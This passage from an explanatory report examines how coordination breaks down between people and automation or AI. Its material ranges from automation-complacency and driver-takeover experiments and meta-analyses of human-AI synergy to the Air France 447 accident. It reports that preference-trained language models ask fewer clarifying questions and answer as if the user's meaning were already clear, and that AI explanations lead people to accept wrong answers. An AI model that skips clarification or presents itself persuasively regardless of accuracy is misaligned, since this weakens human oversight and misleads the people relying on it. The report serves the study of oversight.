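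An earlier paper, *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), gives a different answer for equal partners. It uses correlations between the parties' underlying confidence scores. Its formula implies that the weaker party stops adding anything when the correlation equals the ratio of the weaker party's ability to the stronger's. For equals that ratio is 1, so they could gain at any lower correlation. This seems more plausible, because two equally good judges who sometimes disagree should be able to help each other if their confidence is informative. In image sorting, Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people.

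These calculations assume that whoever combines the answers knows how good each party is and how far their errors overlap. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked what happens when the person doesn't know the AI's quality. Using the AI is then certain to help only if:

γ < δ × (the share of variation in the person's estimates that is noise)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two parties' errors, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth. The better the person, the smaller the share of noise and the less overlap in errors the team can tolerate. Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.96 between human and language-model errors on one set of forecasting questions, and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments. Prompting the model to reason as a contrarian lowered these correlations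 to 0.50 and −0.34, but most other prompts changed them little.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for combining human and AI answers will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it almost always defers to the same one. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) proves that the combination cannot beat both parties if one of them is at least as good as the other in every kind of case. These results are consistent with the observation in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) that human-AI combinations often do worse than the stronger partner in experiments, though most of the experiments predate the latest language models. The theorems don't show that correlated errors caused the poor performance, and they don't cover teams whose members discuss a problem and reach an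 answer neither had proposed.

Adding more reviewers runs into the same limit. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who all see very few positive cases can develop correlated errors, so a majority vote may repeat the shared mistake. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) had more success with AI reviewers. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. However, he did not measure false alarms, and pooling every reviewer's complaints would also pool their false alarms.

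### Losing information along a chain

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. Omissions are a particular problem when work passes through many people or AI systems.

Suppose the nurse who wanted bed 12 kept empty because of the patient in bed 11 had recorded his reason, and it had to pass through six handoffs between staff, software and departments to reach the person who assigns the bed. If each handoff preserves the reason with probability p, it survives n handoffs with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95, it survives all six with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, so it is lost about one time in four. After 14 handoffs, it is more likely to be lost than to survive. For the reason to survive six handoffs with probability 0.95, each handoff would have to preserve it about 99.1% of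 the time.

This calculation assumes that the handoffs are independent. If the losses have a common cause, the chain may do better than the formula predicts. For example, a form might have no box for one kind of reason, which 5% of patients have, while every other reason gets through. Each handoff then has an average success rate of 95%, and so does the whole chain. With a second opinion, a common cause has the opposite effect and makes the team less reliable. The chain does worse than the formula predicts if each retelling makes the reason vaguer and the next person less likely to pass it on.

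The formula also assumes that nobody recovers what is missing. If people noticed and repaired half of the losses at each step, survival over six handoffs would rise to about 0.86. Litvak's tests with omissions suggest this may be difficult, although he tested AI reviewers of papers, not hospital staff. Klein and colleagues' cases suggest people might also fail to ask for what is missing. Letting the last person read the nurse's original note would avoid the problem by cutting six handoffs to one.

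This is the clearest coordination breakdown of the four models. Everyone can act sensibly on the information they received, and the harm would not occur if the person assigning the bed knew the nurse's plan. But the 0.95 rate is invented, and a real hospital's rate could be much higher or lower.

### Too many calls for help

People who supervise AI systems often share the work, on the assumption that the systems won't all need attention at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 driverless cars and 25 remote helpers, and each car asks for advice once every 100 minutes on average. The helpers get about 10 requests a minute and spend 2 minutes on each, so about 20 of them are busy at any time. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives an average wait of about five seconds.

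Then a single event makes every car ask for help five times as often. Now 50 requests arrive each minute and the helpers can handle 12.5, so the queue grows by 37.5 a minute. After five minutes, about 190 cars are waiting, and a new request will wait about 15 minutes. These are upper estimates, because a car that is already waiting doesn't ask again. Allowing for that gives a queue of about 160 and a wait of 12 to 13 minutes. If the event ends then, the helpers can handle only 2.5 more requests a minute than come in, so clearing the queue could take up to 75 minutes.

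The staffing plan works as long as the cars need help independently of one another. When one cause affects them all, as in the Waymo stoppage in San Francisco, the ordinary average is a poor guide, and the invented company would need 100 helpers to keep up. Daw (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, had already built a staffing model for remote support in which requests arrive in large batches. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) warned that remote drivers could probably not cope if a whole city suddenly needed them, comparing a hypothetical 147,000 requests with 19,072 available drivers.

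The shortage of 75 helpers is not in itself a coordination breakdown, because better information would not have supplied them. It would contribute to one if the cars' designers had assumed that helpers would answer within seconds while the support team had planned only for ordinary days.

Queues can also grow without a surge if some tasks take much longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat a human team as a single server and give the average wait as:

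ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average time per task

In this formula, ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, and c² measures how much task times vary. The first factor is 4 when the team is 80% busy and 19 when it is 95% busy. Once work arrives as fast as the team can do it, the wait grows without limit.

Suppose three tasks an hour reach one employee, and each takes exactly 10 minutes by hand. The average wait is 5 minutes. With an AI system drafting the work, the employee spends 5 minutes checking each task, but one in 20 comes back later and takes another 80 minutes to repair. The average time per task falls to 9 minutes, yet the average wait rises to 17.5 minutes because the occasional long repair delays the tasks behind it. If repairs were short, the AI would shorten the queue.

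Bartolucci and Vivo also show that reviewers with a backlog have good reason to check less, since each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. The effect on the error rate depends on the reviewer. The one checking insurance claims did more harm than good, so checking only half of the claims would lower the joint error rate from 5.8% to 5.4%. With a reviewer who rarely introduces an error into a correct claim, skipping half the checks would let more errors through when the team had the least time to fix them.

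## Laboratory experiments on people working with automation and AI

In a laboratory, researchers can choose when a machine fails and count how many people notice. They first used such experiments to find out how well people supervise automation that usually works. Later experiments timed how quickly drivers took back control of automated cars, and newer ones measure whether people and AI systems make better decisions together than separately.

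### Watching automation that usually works

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The system missed some, and the participants had to catch those.

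A report from the year before, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes an experiment of this kind with 24 adults. Sixteen times in every 10-minute block, the pointer on one of four gauges drifted from its normal position. If the automation caught the drift, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. If it missed the drift, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

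Some participants had automation with constant reliability, which caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block or 9 in every block. For the others, the reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Both groups had been equally good at spotting malfunctions by hand, and they did not differ significantly in the first block with automation. In all eleven later blocks, people with variable automation caught significantly more of the malfunctions that the automation missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not catch up with the variable group.

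Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's work. She argued that people who repeatedly encounter a device that behaves the same way form a fixed view of it early and stop examining it. Changes in the device's reliability keep people examining it.

Participants may have had good reason to look less often at gauges that seldom needed attention, since they had two other tasks and the researchers had told them to concentrate on those. This could explain the results for people who had to step in only twice per block, but it is less convincing for those who had to step in seven times and did no better. The lack of a difference between the groups also fits poorly with Bainbridge's theory, which implies that people should monitor more reliable automation less well. But both levels of reliability were far below what an airline would accept, so the experiment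 could have missed an effect that appears only when failures are very rare.

When monitoring was people's only task, they did it very well, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Poor monitoring therefore came from divided attention and not simply from boredom, which was the problem in the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited. Divided attention is harder to avoid in practice, since companies usually automate a task so that people can do something else.

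Under the working test, the missed malfunctions were partly a coordination breakdown. The automation failed to detect them, which was a component fault, but a participant who had known about the failure could have pressed the key in time. The green light encouraged participants to believe there was no malfunction.

An air-traffic simulation in 1989 tested whether people would be less alert and miss more conflicts between aircraft when a computer helped to find them, and the results supported neither prediction. In a 2005 simulation, however, far fewer experienced controllers noticed a conflict after their warning device failed than when they had been looking for conflicts manually. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed such work in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove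 it.

The 1992 report also describes an experiment in which 24 young adults did the same three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated, then by hand again, and repeated the cycle four times. Automating one task made people better at steering and at monitoring the gauges, although the benefit shrank with practice. The researchers found no lasting loss of performance when participants went back to doing everything by hand. Short periods of automation therefore seem harmless, though months of it may not be. This result limits Bainbridge's argument but doesn't contradict it, because she would not have expected skills to fade in ten minutes.

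### Hands on the wheel before awareness of the traffic

A takeover is a handoff in which a person takes back direct control from an automated system. Researchers have studied takeovers most closely in cars that drive themselves on some roads but signal the driver to take over when the automation reaches a limit.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies, almost all of them in simulators. They counted the time from the car's request, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Across 520 experimental conditions the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within the same study show what makes drivers faster or slower:

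| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget, compared with a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Request to take over, compared with no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
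| Audible or vibrating request, compared with a visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of request come from five or fewer studies each.

The time budget is how long the driver has before the car reaches the hazard or the limit of what it can handle. Drivers with more time took longer to take over, waiting nearly 20 seconds on average in the slowest condition, a 60-second countdown. Takeover time therefore measures when drivers choose to act as well as how quickly they can, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability from their motivation. A slow takeover can also be a better one. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, note that drivers with longer time budgets have generally taken over more slowly and driven better afterwards.

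The average time drivers take to resume control is also a poor guide to how much time a car should allow, because the slowest drivers need much longer. According to Claims Journal's *Secondary Tasks Delay Takeover Time in Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control at 70 mph when nothing was wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers' times varied much more in conditions where the average was slower.

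A driver who has touched the wheel may not yet know what is happening on the road. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed the steps of a takeover separately. They simulated a drive at 120 km/h on a German motorway for 60 people aged 20 to 76. One group drove by hand, another watched the automation, a third read newspaper articles on a tablet and a fourth played Tetris. After about five minutes, the car signalled the three automated groups to take over, and the manual drivers received a warning at the same point.

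Of the drivers who had been most distracted, 90% looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within 6 to 7, and had switched off the automation within 7 to 8. But it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% of them to check a mirror and the speedometer. A car travelling at 120 km/h covers 400 to 500 metres in that time. Manual drivers also took time to make these checks, so automation added at most 5 seconds.

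A glance at a mirror is only a rough sign of situation awareness, since a person can look without understanding. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report on the UK government's website, cites studies with estimates ranging from 3 to 20 seconds for how long drivers take to regain awareness after a request to take over. According to the report, drivers can take in basic information about their surroundings quickly, but more complex activities take longer.

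These results show that a handoff can fail if a car's software gives up control as soon as the driver touches the wheel, because the driver needs several more seconds to take over fully. Kuehn and colleagues therefore recommend that the automation stay active until the driver has clearly signalled that they are ready. In their simulator, the car kept its lane and its distance until the driver took over. If nobody took over within ten seconds, the car stopped by itself, as it had to for some drivers.

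It is less certain that late awareness causes crashes. The drivers who had used automation braked for a hazard as quickly as the manual drivers, kept just as far from the car in front, and had collisions and near misses about as often. *Emergency automation off*, an experiment in which 30 people watched a video while the car drove, also suggests that drivers can avoid a hazard before they fully understand the situation. Few did so safely with two seconds' notice, but most did with five or eight. Five seconds may be enough to steer around an obstacle but not to find out whether another car is in the next lane.

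More recent experiments measure awareness more directly. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers took control from the car nine times, with three levels of traffic and three kinds of distraction. The researchers used questionnaires and eye movements to estimate the drivers' awareness and spare mental capacity, and compared these estimates with the quality of the driving. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which the car signalled drivers to take over seven seconds before a collision. Afterwards, drivers said how much more or less time they would have liked. Their answers help show whether a driver who reacted in time also felt in control, which reaction times can't measure.

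Every one of these drivers was either alerted by the car or saw the automation stop. Kuehn and colleagues' participants even knew that the car would detect every situation it couldn't handle. People supervising other machines often have no such cue. A car or an AI agent that doesn't detect its own mistake gives no warning, so its supervisor's task is more like that of the people watching Parasuraman's gauges.

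### Checking answers from a language model

People who supervise language models have to judge whether an answer is right, often on subjects where the model seems more knowledgeable than they are. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias*, using the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They told participants that the model was correct most of the time but not always.

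In one of two studies, participants read long answers from an AI model and searched the internet to check them. Half also received guidance from the model on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Searching seems to have reassured people instead of exposing errors. In the other study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with the model, which was right about 75% of the time. Reading the model's arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when its own answer was wrong, but gave no advantage overall.

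Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful result from 2022, when Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. The new analysis suggests that some of this success came from people answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise going along with the model. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The longer conversations may have made their answers worse, but people probably also asked more about the questions they found hardest.

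If the strategy was that simple, people will gain less from it as models come to know almost everything that people know. But this doesn't mean that the people in these experiments misunderstood the AI system. They knew that it made mistakes, but they didn't know the right answer. By the working test, many of these failures are therefore component faults that a reviewer missed rather than coordination breakdowns. A failure would be a coordination breakdown if, for example, a participant had assumed that the model had looked up a fact when it had only produced it from memory.

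The experiments also leave out much of what supervising an AI agent involves. Participants judged one answer at a time, and the model could not change files or send messages while they were thinking. Someone supervising an agent that works for hours must decide when to look as well as what to believe. The gauge experiments cover when to look and Recchia's studies cover what to believe, but a person reviewing an agent's code must decide both at once.

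### Whether teams beat their better member

When researchers say that AI improved people's performance, they can mean augmentation, where a person with AI does better than the person alone, or synergy, where the person and AI together do better than either does alone. A weak chess player who copies every move from a strong program shows a great deal of augmentation but no synergy.

Most reviews of this research combine results using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of how much the scores vary. For two groups of people:

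g = (difference between the average scores ÷ standard deviation) × a correction for small samples

Suppose that people score 64 on average without AI and 70 with it, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The difference is 0.6 standard deviations. Hedges' g corrects this for small samples, which reduces it to 0.59 with 20 people in each group. Because g has no units, researchers can combine results for test scores, error rates and working times, but a g of 0.5 for speed may matter much less in practice than the same g for avoiding errors.

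Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (augmentation of 0.64, a medium to large effect) but worse than the better partner alone (synergy of −0.23). Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, such as classifiers.

In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found 1,955 effect sizes in 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. The pattern was the same:

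| Review | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, mostly older AI | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| 2026, generative AI | 0.53 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. The 2026 estimate for synergy is lower than the earlier one, but its margin of error (−0.52 to −0.18) includes the earlier estimate, so the difference doesn't show that teams have become worse.

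The estimate of synergy is based on much less data than the estimate of augmentation, because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 of 451 experiments, came with a measurement of the AI working alone. Experiments that tested the AI alone may have used different tasks from those that didn't. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with unusual results, the estimated loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20.

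The comparison is also slightly biased. Chance partly determines which partner scores higher in an experiment, so using the higher score as the baseline makes it a little too hard to beat. If two equally good partners each had a score based on 50 independent observations, the higher score would overstate their true level by about 0.08 standard deviations on average. This bias could explain part of the gap but not most of it.

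#### One experiment in percentages

The 2024 review illustrates such a loss with an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Working with the AI improved people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they were still four points less accurate than the AI alone.

A simple model of people's behaviour gives almost exactly this result. If they followed the AI on 78% of the reviews, chosen without any idea of when it was wrong, and used their own judgement on the rest, they would be right 69% of the time:

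0.78 × 73% + 0.22 × 55% = 69%

Real participants may not have behaved like this. Someone could have caught some of the AI's mistakes but lost the benefit by overruling it when it was right. Both behaviours can produce the same overall accuracy, so that figure can't distinguish between them.

In another of the review's examples, however, people and AI did better together than either did alone. At identifying birds in pictures, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. If their errors were independent, at least one of them would have been right about 95% of the time, so together they achieved most of the possible improvement over people alone.

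#### What made a difference

The two examples fit a pattern in the 2024 review. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, teams typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner, and better than either partner alone when the person was stronger. Working together also tended to reduce performance in making decisions and improve it in creating content.

The 2026 update gives less support to the idea that a stronger person makes a better team. AI improved people's performance by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the person was. When the person is stronger, augmentation and synergy both compare the team with the person working alone. Generative AI may help people less when they are already better at a task.

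Teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task showed more augmentation and more synergy, even though dividing a task creates handoffs where information can be lost. In a short experiment with one or two handoffs, the benefit of giving each partner the work it does best could easily outweigh that risk. It might not in a hospital or a software company with dozens of handoffs.

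In the 2024 review, AI explanations made no significant difference to synergy, but in the 2026 update, people gained more from AI that explained its answers. These findings are compatible if an explanation mainly makes people more willing to follow the AI. When the AI is usually better than the person, following it more often would improve the person's score even if they were no better at noticing its mistakes, but it would not help them score higher than the AI alone.

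In experiments reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations did not increase the team's advantage over the person or the AI working alone. Newer language models might give more useful explanations, but those explanations should still be tested on whether they help people reject wrong answers as well as accept right ones.

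Vaccaro and colleagues warn against treating any of these patterns as causal. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from others in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and the researchers analyzed each factor separately. They tested many factors without adjusting for the number of tests, so some findings are probably due to chance. About 94% of the variation in the results on synergy reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, possibly because journals published small studies mainly when their results were impressive. People recruited through online piecework platforms gained less from AI than others did, so experiments that rely on them may understate what employees would gain.

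Another unusual weakness of the update is that AI agents carried it out. They searched for papers, narrowed 15,495 records to 420 papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers registered the method in advance and checked 30 papers at each stage. An agent built on a different company's model then checked another 30 at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

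Even if the checking agent would have noticed every error, finding none in 30 papers is compatible with errors in almost 10% of all the papers. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies may share blind spots and make similar mistakes. However, the agents probably did not invent the overall pattern, because it agrees with the 2024 review, which people carried out by conventional methods.

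#### What a shortfall counts as

The negative figure for synergy doesn't measure how often coordination breaks down. A team that identifies 69% of fake reviews when the AI alone could have identified 73% has not had an accident. If the alternative was a person working alone, the team has prevented mistakes. A company may also keep a person involved for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as a legal duty to have someone answer for the decision.

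Even where the shortfall matters, it has several possible causes. Some people rely on the AI when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right, but only some of these mistakes come from a false belief about what the AI has checked. The experiments also leave out most other forms of breakdown. The participants usually knew who had the final decision, no notes were lost between departments, and the AI couldn't act without them.

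These experiments can't show whether coordination breakdowns are more common than autonomous misbehaviour, because the researchers decided what the AI would do and how often it would be wrong. An AI system that only offers advice has few opportunities to exceed its authority, so a low rate of misbehaviour would reflect the experiment's design.

### When an improved AI makes the team worse

Experiments on AI updates come closer to isolating a coordination breakdown, because the AI improves while the person's idea of it stays the same. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues studied people who had learned from experience when to trust an AI system's recommendations. The researchers then replaced the system with one that was more accurate overall but made mistakes where the old one had been reliable. Such an update could lower the team's performance.

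For example, suppose the insurance office's AI system codes 1,000 claims and gets 200 wrong, all of them foreign. The reviewer has noticed this, so she codes every foreign claim by hand and accepts the rest. If she makes no mistakes, no errors remain. Then the supplier releases a version that gets only 100 claims wrong, all of them domestic. The reviewer keeps coding the foreign claims by hand, which is no longer necessary, and lets all 100 errors through.

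Bansal and colleagues measured how compatible an update is with what users have learned:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

The old system coded 800 claims correctly, and the new one gets 700 of those right, so the compatibility is 87.5%. An update whose 100 errors were all among the foreign claims would be just as accurate but 100% compatible, and the reviewer's habit would still protect the office. When Bansal and colleagues retrained AI systems on data about criminal reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths, standard methods did not produce compatible updates.

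This case meets the working test more clearly than a team's shortfall does. If the reviewer had known which claims the new version was likely to miscode, she would have checked those instead, and she would not have needed to know the right code for any of them. This can happen without any AI system breaking an instruction, and the supplier's new version is a real improvement.

The example is deliberately simplified so that all of the new version's errors fall among claims the reviewer doesn't check. A real update would probably leave some among the claims the reviewer still checks. People can also learn a new pattern of errors if they find out quickly when they were wrong. The risk is greatest where feedback comes late or never, and where the supplier changes the system again before users have got used to the last version. Changes to language models are even harder to adjust to, because users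 may never have clearly understood where the old version failed.

### Fewer questions from the machine

Common ground between a user and an AI system depends on the system finding out what the user means, as well as on the user's picture of the system. People find out what others mean with short questions, acknowledgements and follow-ups. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024), Omar Shaikh and colleagues tested whether language models do the same. They took conversations between people, including lessons and emotional support, and had models write the next turn in place of one of the speakers. The models used fewer questions, acknowledgements and follow-ups than people had at the same points, and tended to write as though the other person's meaning was already clear.

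The way companies train the models seems to be part of the cause. Shaikh and colleagues found that training on people's preferences between answers made such moves rarer. People comparing two replies may well prefer one that answers immediately over one that asks what they meant, and a model trained on thousands of these choices learns to ask less. In the hospital example, an agent trained this way would be more likely to reply "Understood" than to ask how long "for now" should last.

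The comparison is limited because the models were continuing conversations they had not taken part in, and newer models may produce more questions. A low count also isn't a failure in itself, since a model can need fewer questions if it interprets people correctly. A stronger test has to connect the missing questions with what happens later. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh et al., 2025) examined records of real conversations with AI assistants and found that early failures to establish understanding predicted later breakdowns. This supports the theory of common ground, but an unusually difficult request could have caused both. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give people the same task with and without clarifying questions from the AI system.

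## Accident investigations of aircraft and self-driving cars

Laboratory experiments usually isolate a single handoff, but in an accident several handoffs can go wrong within minutes, often among people who have worked with the equipment for years. Official investigators can reconstruct what each person and machine did, and then ask why the designers built the system that way.

### How an official investigation works

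Air accident investigations follow Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. When Air France flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic in 2009, France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, investigated because the aircraft was registered in France. Brazil, the United States, Britain, Germany and Senegal sent representatives. The BEA set up working groups on the sea search, maintenance, operations and the aircraft's systems. It sent the participants a draft of its final report for comment before publishing it.

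Searchers took almost two years to find the wreck, which lay 3,900 metres down. In May 2011 they brought up the two flight recorders. One held about 1,300 kinds of measurement from the flight, and the other held two hours of cockpit audio. After a first analysis, the BEA added a human factors group to better understand the crew's behaviour. The group included pilots, a cognitive scientist and a doctor. The final report came out in July 2012.

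Recorders are valuable because people who have lost track of a situation make poor witnesses to it. A recording can show what a pilot did with the controls while a warning sounded, and surviving pilots can explain in interviews what they believed at the time. But the evidence has gaps, as when Flight 447's recorder stored the airspeed on the left-hand display but not the right-hand one, leaving no record of the speed shown to the pilot flying the aircraft, who sat on the right.

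The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains its rules in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash of a self-driving Uber car. The NTSB does not assign blame or liability, and US law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Witnesses therefore have less reason to withhold information, although they may still worry about their jobs or a criminal charge. The NTSB can also examine choices that a manufacturer or regulator made years earlier, as well as the actions of the person at the controls.

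The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that military boards of inquiry tend to avoid examining the design process because their officers don't want to implicate senior procurement officials. Ten sailors died when the US destroyer John S. McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but the NTSB concluded that the design of the ship's touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. The captain had put the system into a backup mode that let several stations take over the steering, and the crew lost track of which station controlled each propeller's thrust. Investigators who looked only at the crew could easily have treated this confused handoff as carelessness.

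### Air France 447

Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. At about two in the morning, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in charge. The one in the right-hand seat was flying and standing in for the captain, and the one in the left-hand seat was monitoring. Before leaving, the captain attended their briefing, in which the pilot flying warned of more turbulence, said that they couldn't climb much for the moment and mentioned a failed data connection with the control centre in Dakar.

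Ten minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The BEA's timeline shows how the aircraft's systems and the pilots responded:

| Time | Aircraft | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The speed on the left display falls from about 275 to 60 knots. | The pilot flying takes the controls and raises the nose. |
| 2:10:16 | The nose rises to 11 degrees and the aircraft climbs. | The monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds. He then asks his colleague several times to descend. |
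| 2:10:36 | The left display shows a valid speed again, 223 knots. | The pilot flying has lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft is still climbing. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. | The pilot flying selects full thrust and raises the nose. The monitoring pilot is calling the captain. |
| About 2:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots. | The pilot flying keeps raising the nose. |
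| 2:11:37 | The aircraft is falling from a peak of about 38,000 feet. | The monitoring pilot takes control, and the pilot flying takes it back almost at once. |
| About 2:11:42 | The speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. | The captain returns. |
| About 2:12:17 | The speeds become valid and the stall warning starts again. | The pilot flying has lowered the nose. |
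| About 2:13:47 | The aircraft is still in the stall. | Both pilots move their sticks at once. The pilot flying tells his colleague to take the controls. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. | |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and no longer produces enough lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. An A330's computers normally prevent a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall, but when the speed readings disagreed, the computers switched to "alternate law", which lacks this protection. A pull on the stick that would normally have been safe could now stall the aircraft. Sarter and Woods had warned about machines that change mode without a command, as these computers did.

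Within about eleven seconds, the monitoring pilot mentioned both the loss of airspeed readings and the switch to alternate law. The recording can't show whether his colleague took this in or connected the switch with his own control inputs.

The stall warning made things worse. The aircraft's computers rejected readings taken at very low airspeeds, so the warning stopped when the stall was deepest. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. A pilot relying on the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem. The warning had sounded for 54 seconds before it stopped. The captain entered the cockpit just before then, and had to work out why the aircraft was falling without the clearest sign of what was wrong.

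The pilots also lost track of one another. The BEA records no callout when they took control from each other at 2:11:37. The two sidesticks on an A330 don't move together, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. If the monitoring pilot or the captain had known more about the inputs on the right-hand stick, they might have told their colleague to stop raising the nose. By the working test, a coordination breakdown was therefore probably one of the causes. It doesn't fully explain the accident, because someone still had to recognise the stall, which takes flying skill rather than knowledge of a colleague's plans. The BEA also lists as a cause the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure.

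The original fault was small. The left display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and all the displayed speeds agreed about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The accident is a good example of Bainbridge's point about takeovers. The crew had to start flying by hand just when the instruments were least reliable, and their first few seconds of handling created a much bigger problem than the ice had.

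### Re-analysing eighteen events

In *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations*, Rayo and colleagues (2025) re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents using "automation-centred process tracing". An analyst follows an event through time, starting from what the automation did. The analyst notes where a mismatch develops between the people's roles, the machines' roles and the actual situation, and whether and how it was resolved. Woods sets out the findings in six groups.

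Automated systems can interfere with a crew by overruling its attempts to fix a problem, as happened in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. One system can also hide another's fault by compensating for it without alerting the crew. The aircraft can then drift into an unusual state from which it is much harder to recover. Bainbridge had warned that automation could hide faults in this way in industrial plants.

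Automatic safeguards can also fail, either by missing a fault, which delays the crew's diagnosis, or by raising a false alert, which can prompt the crew to do something harmful. Other findings show that links between systems spread faults and can turn supposed backups into a single point of failure. Flight 447 is an example. An airliner has several speed probes so that it can manage without one, but ice can block them all at once. Similarly, a second opinion is less useful when it comes from a person or system with the same blind spots as the first.

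Crews find it harder to diagnose problems when the automation is more complex, because the cues are ambiguous or too many alerts sound at once. They also struggle to manage the automation's settings. They may not see that a setting has changed, or be able to tell who or what has authority over a function. When control passes to them, the transfer can be late, large and abrupt. Crews may also have little time to respond, because automation can go wrong in the busiest phases of a flight and its behaviour can speed events up.

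Problems with authority and hidden changes are the clearest examples of coordination breakdown. The other groups are more mixed, since many of the sequences start with a bad sensor or faulty logic, and the coordination breakdown then turns the fault into an emergency. None of the findings depends on a system exceeding its authority.

The findings show crews suffering from automation problems, but according to Woods's summary, crews also play a central part in resolving them, usually by reconfiguring the systems. This makes it harder to say that people are the weak point. The findings describe what can happen, but eighteen chosen events can't show how often it does. An earlier review of 37 accidents in aviation, other vehicles and process control, by the US government's Volpe Center for transport research, has the same limitation.

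### The Patriot shootings

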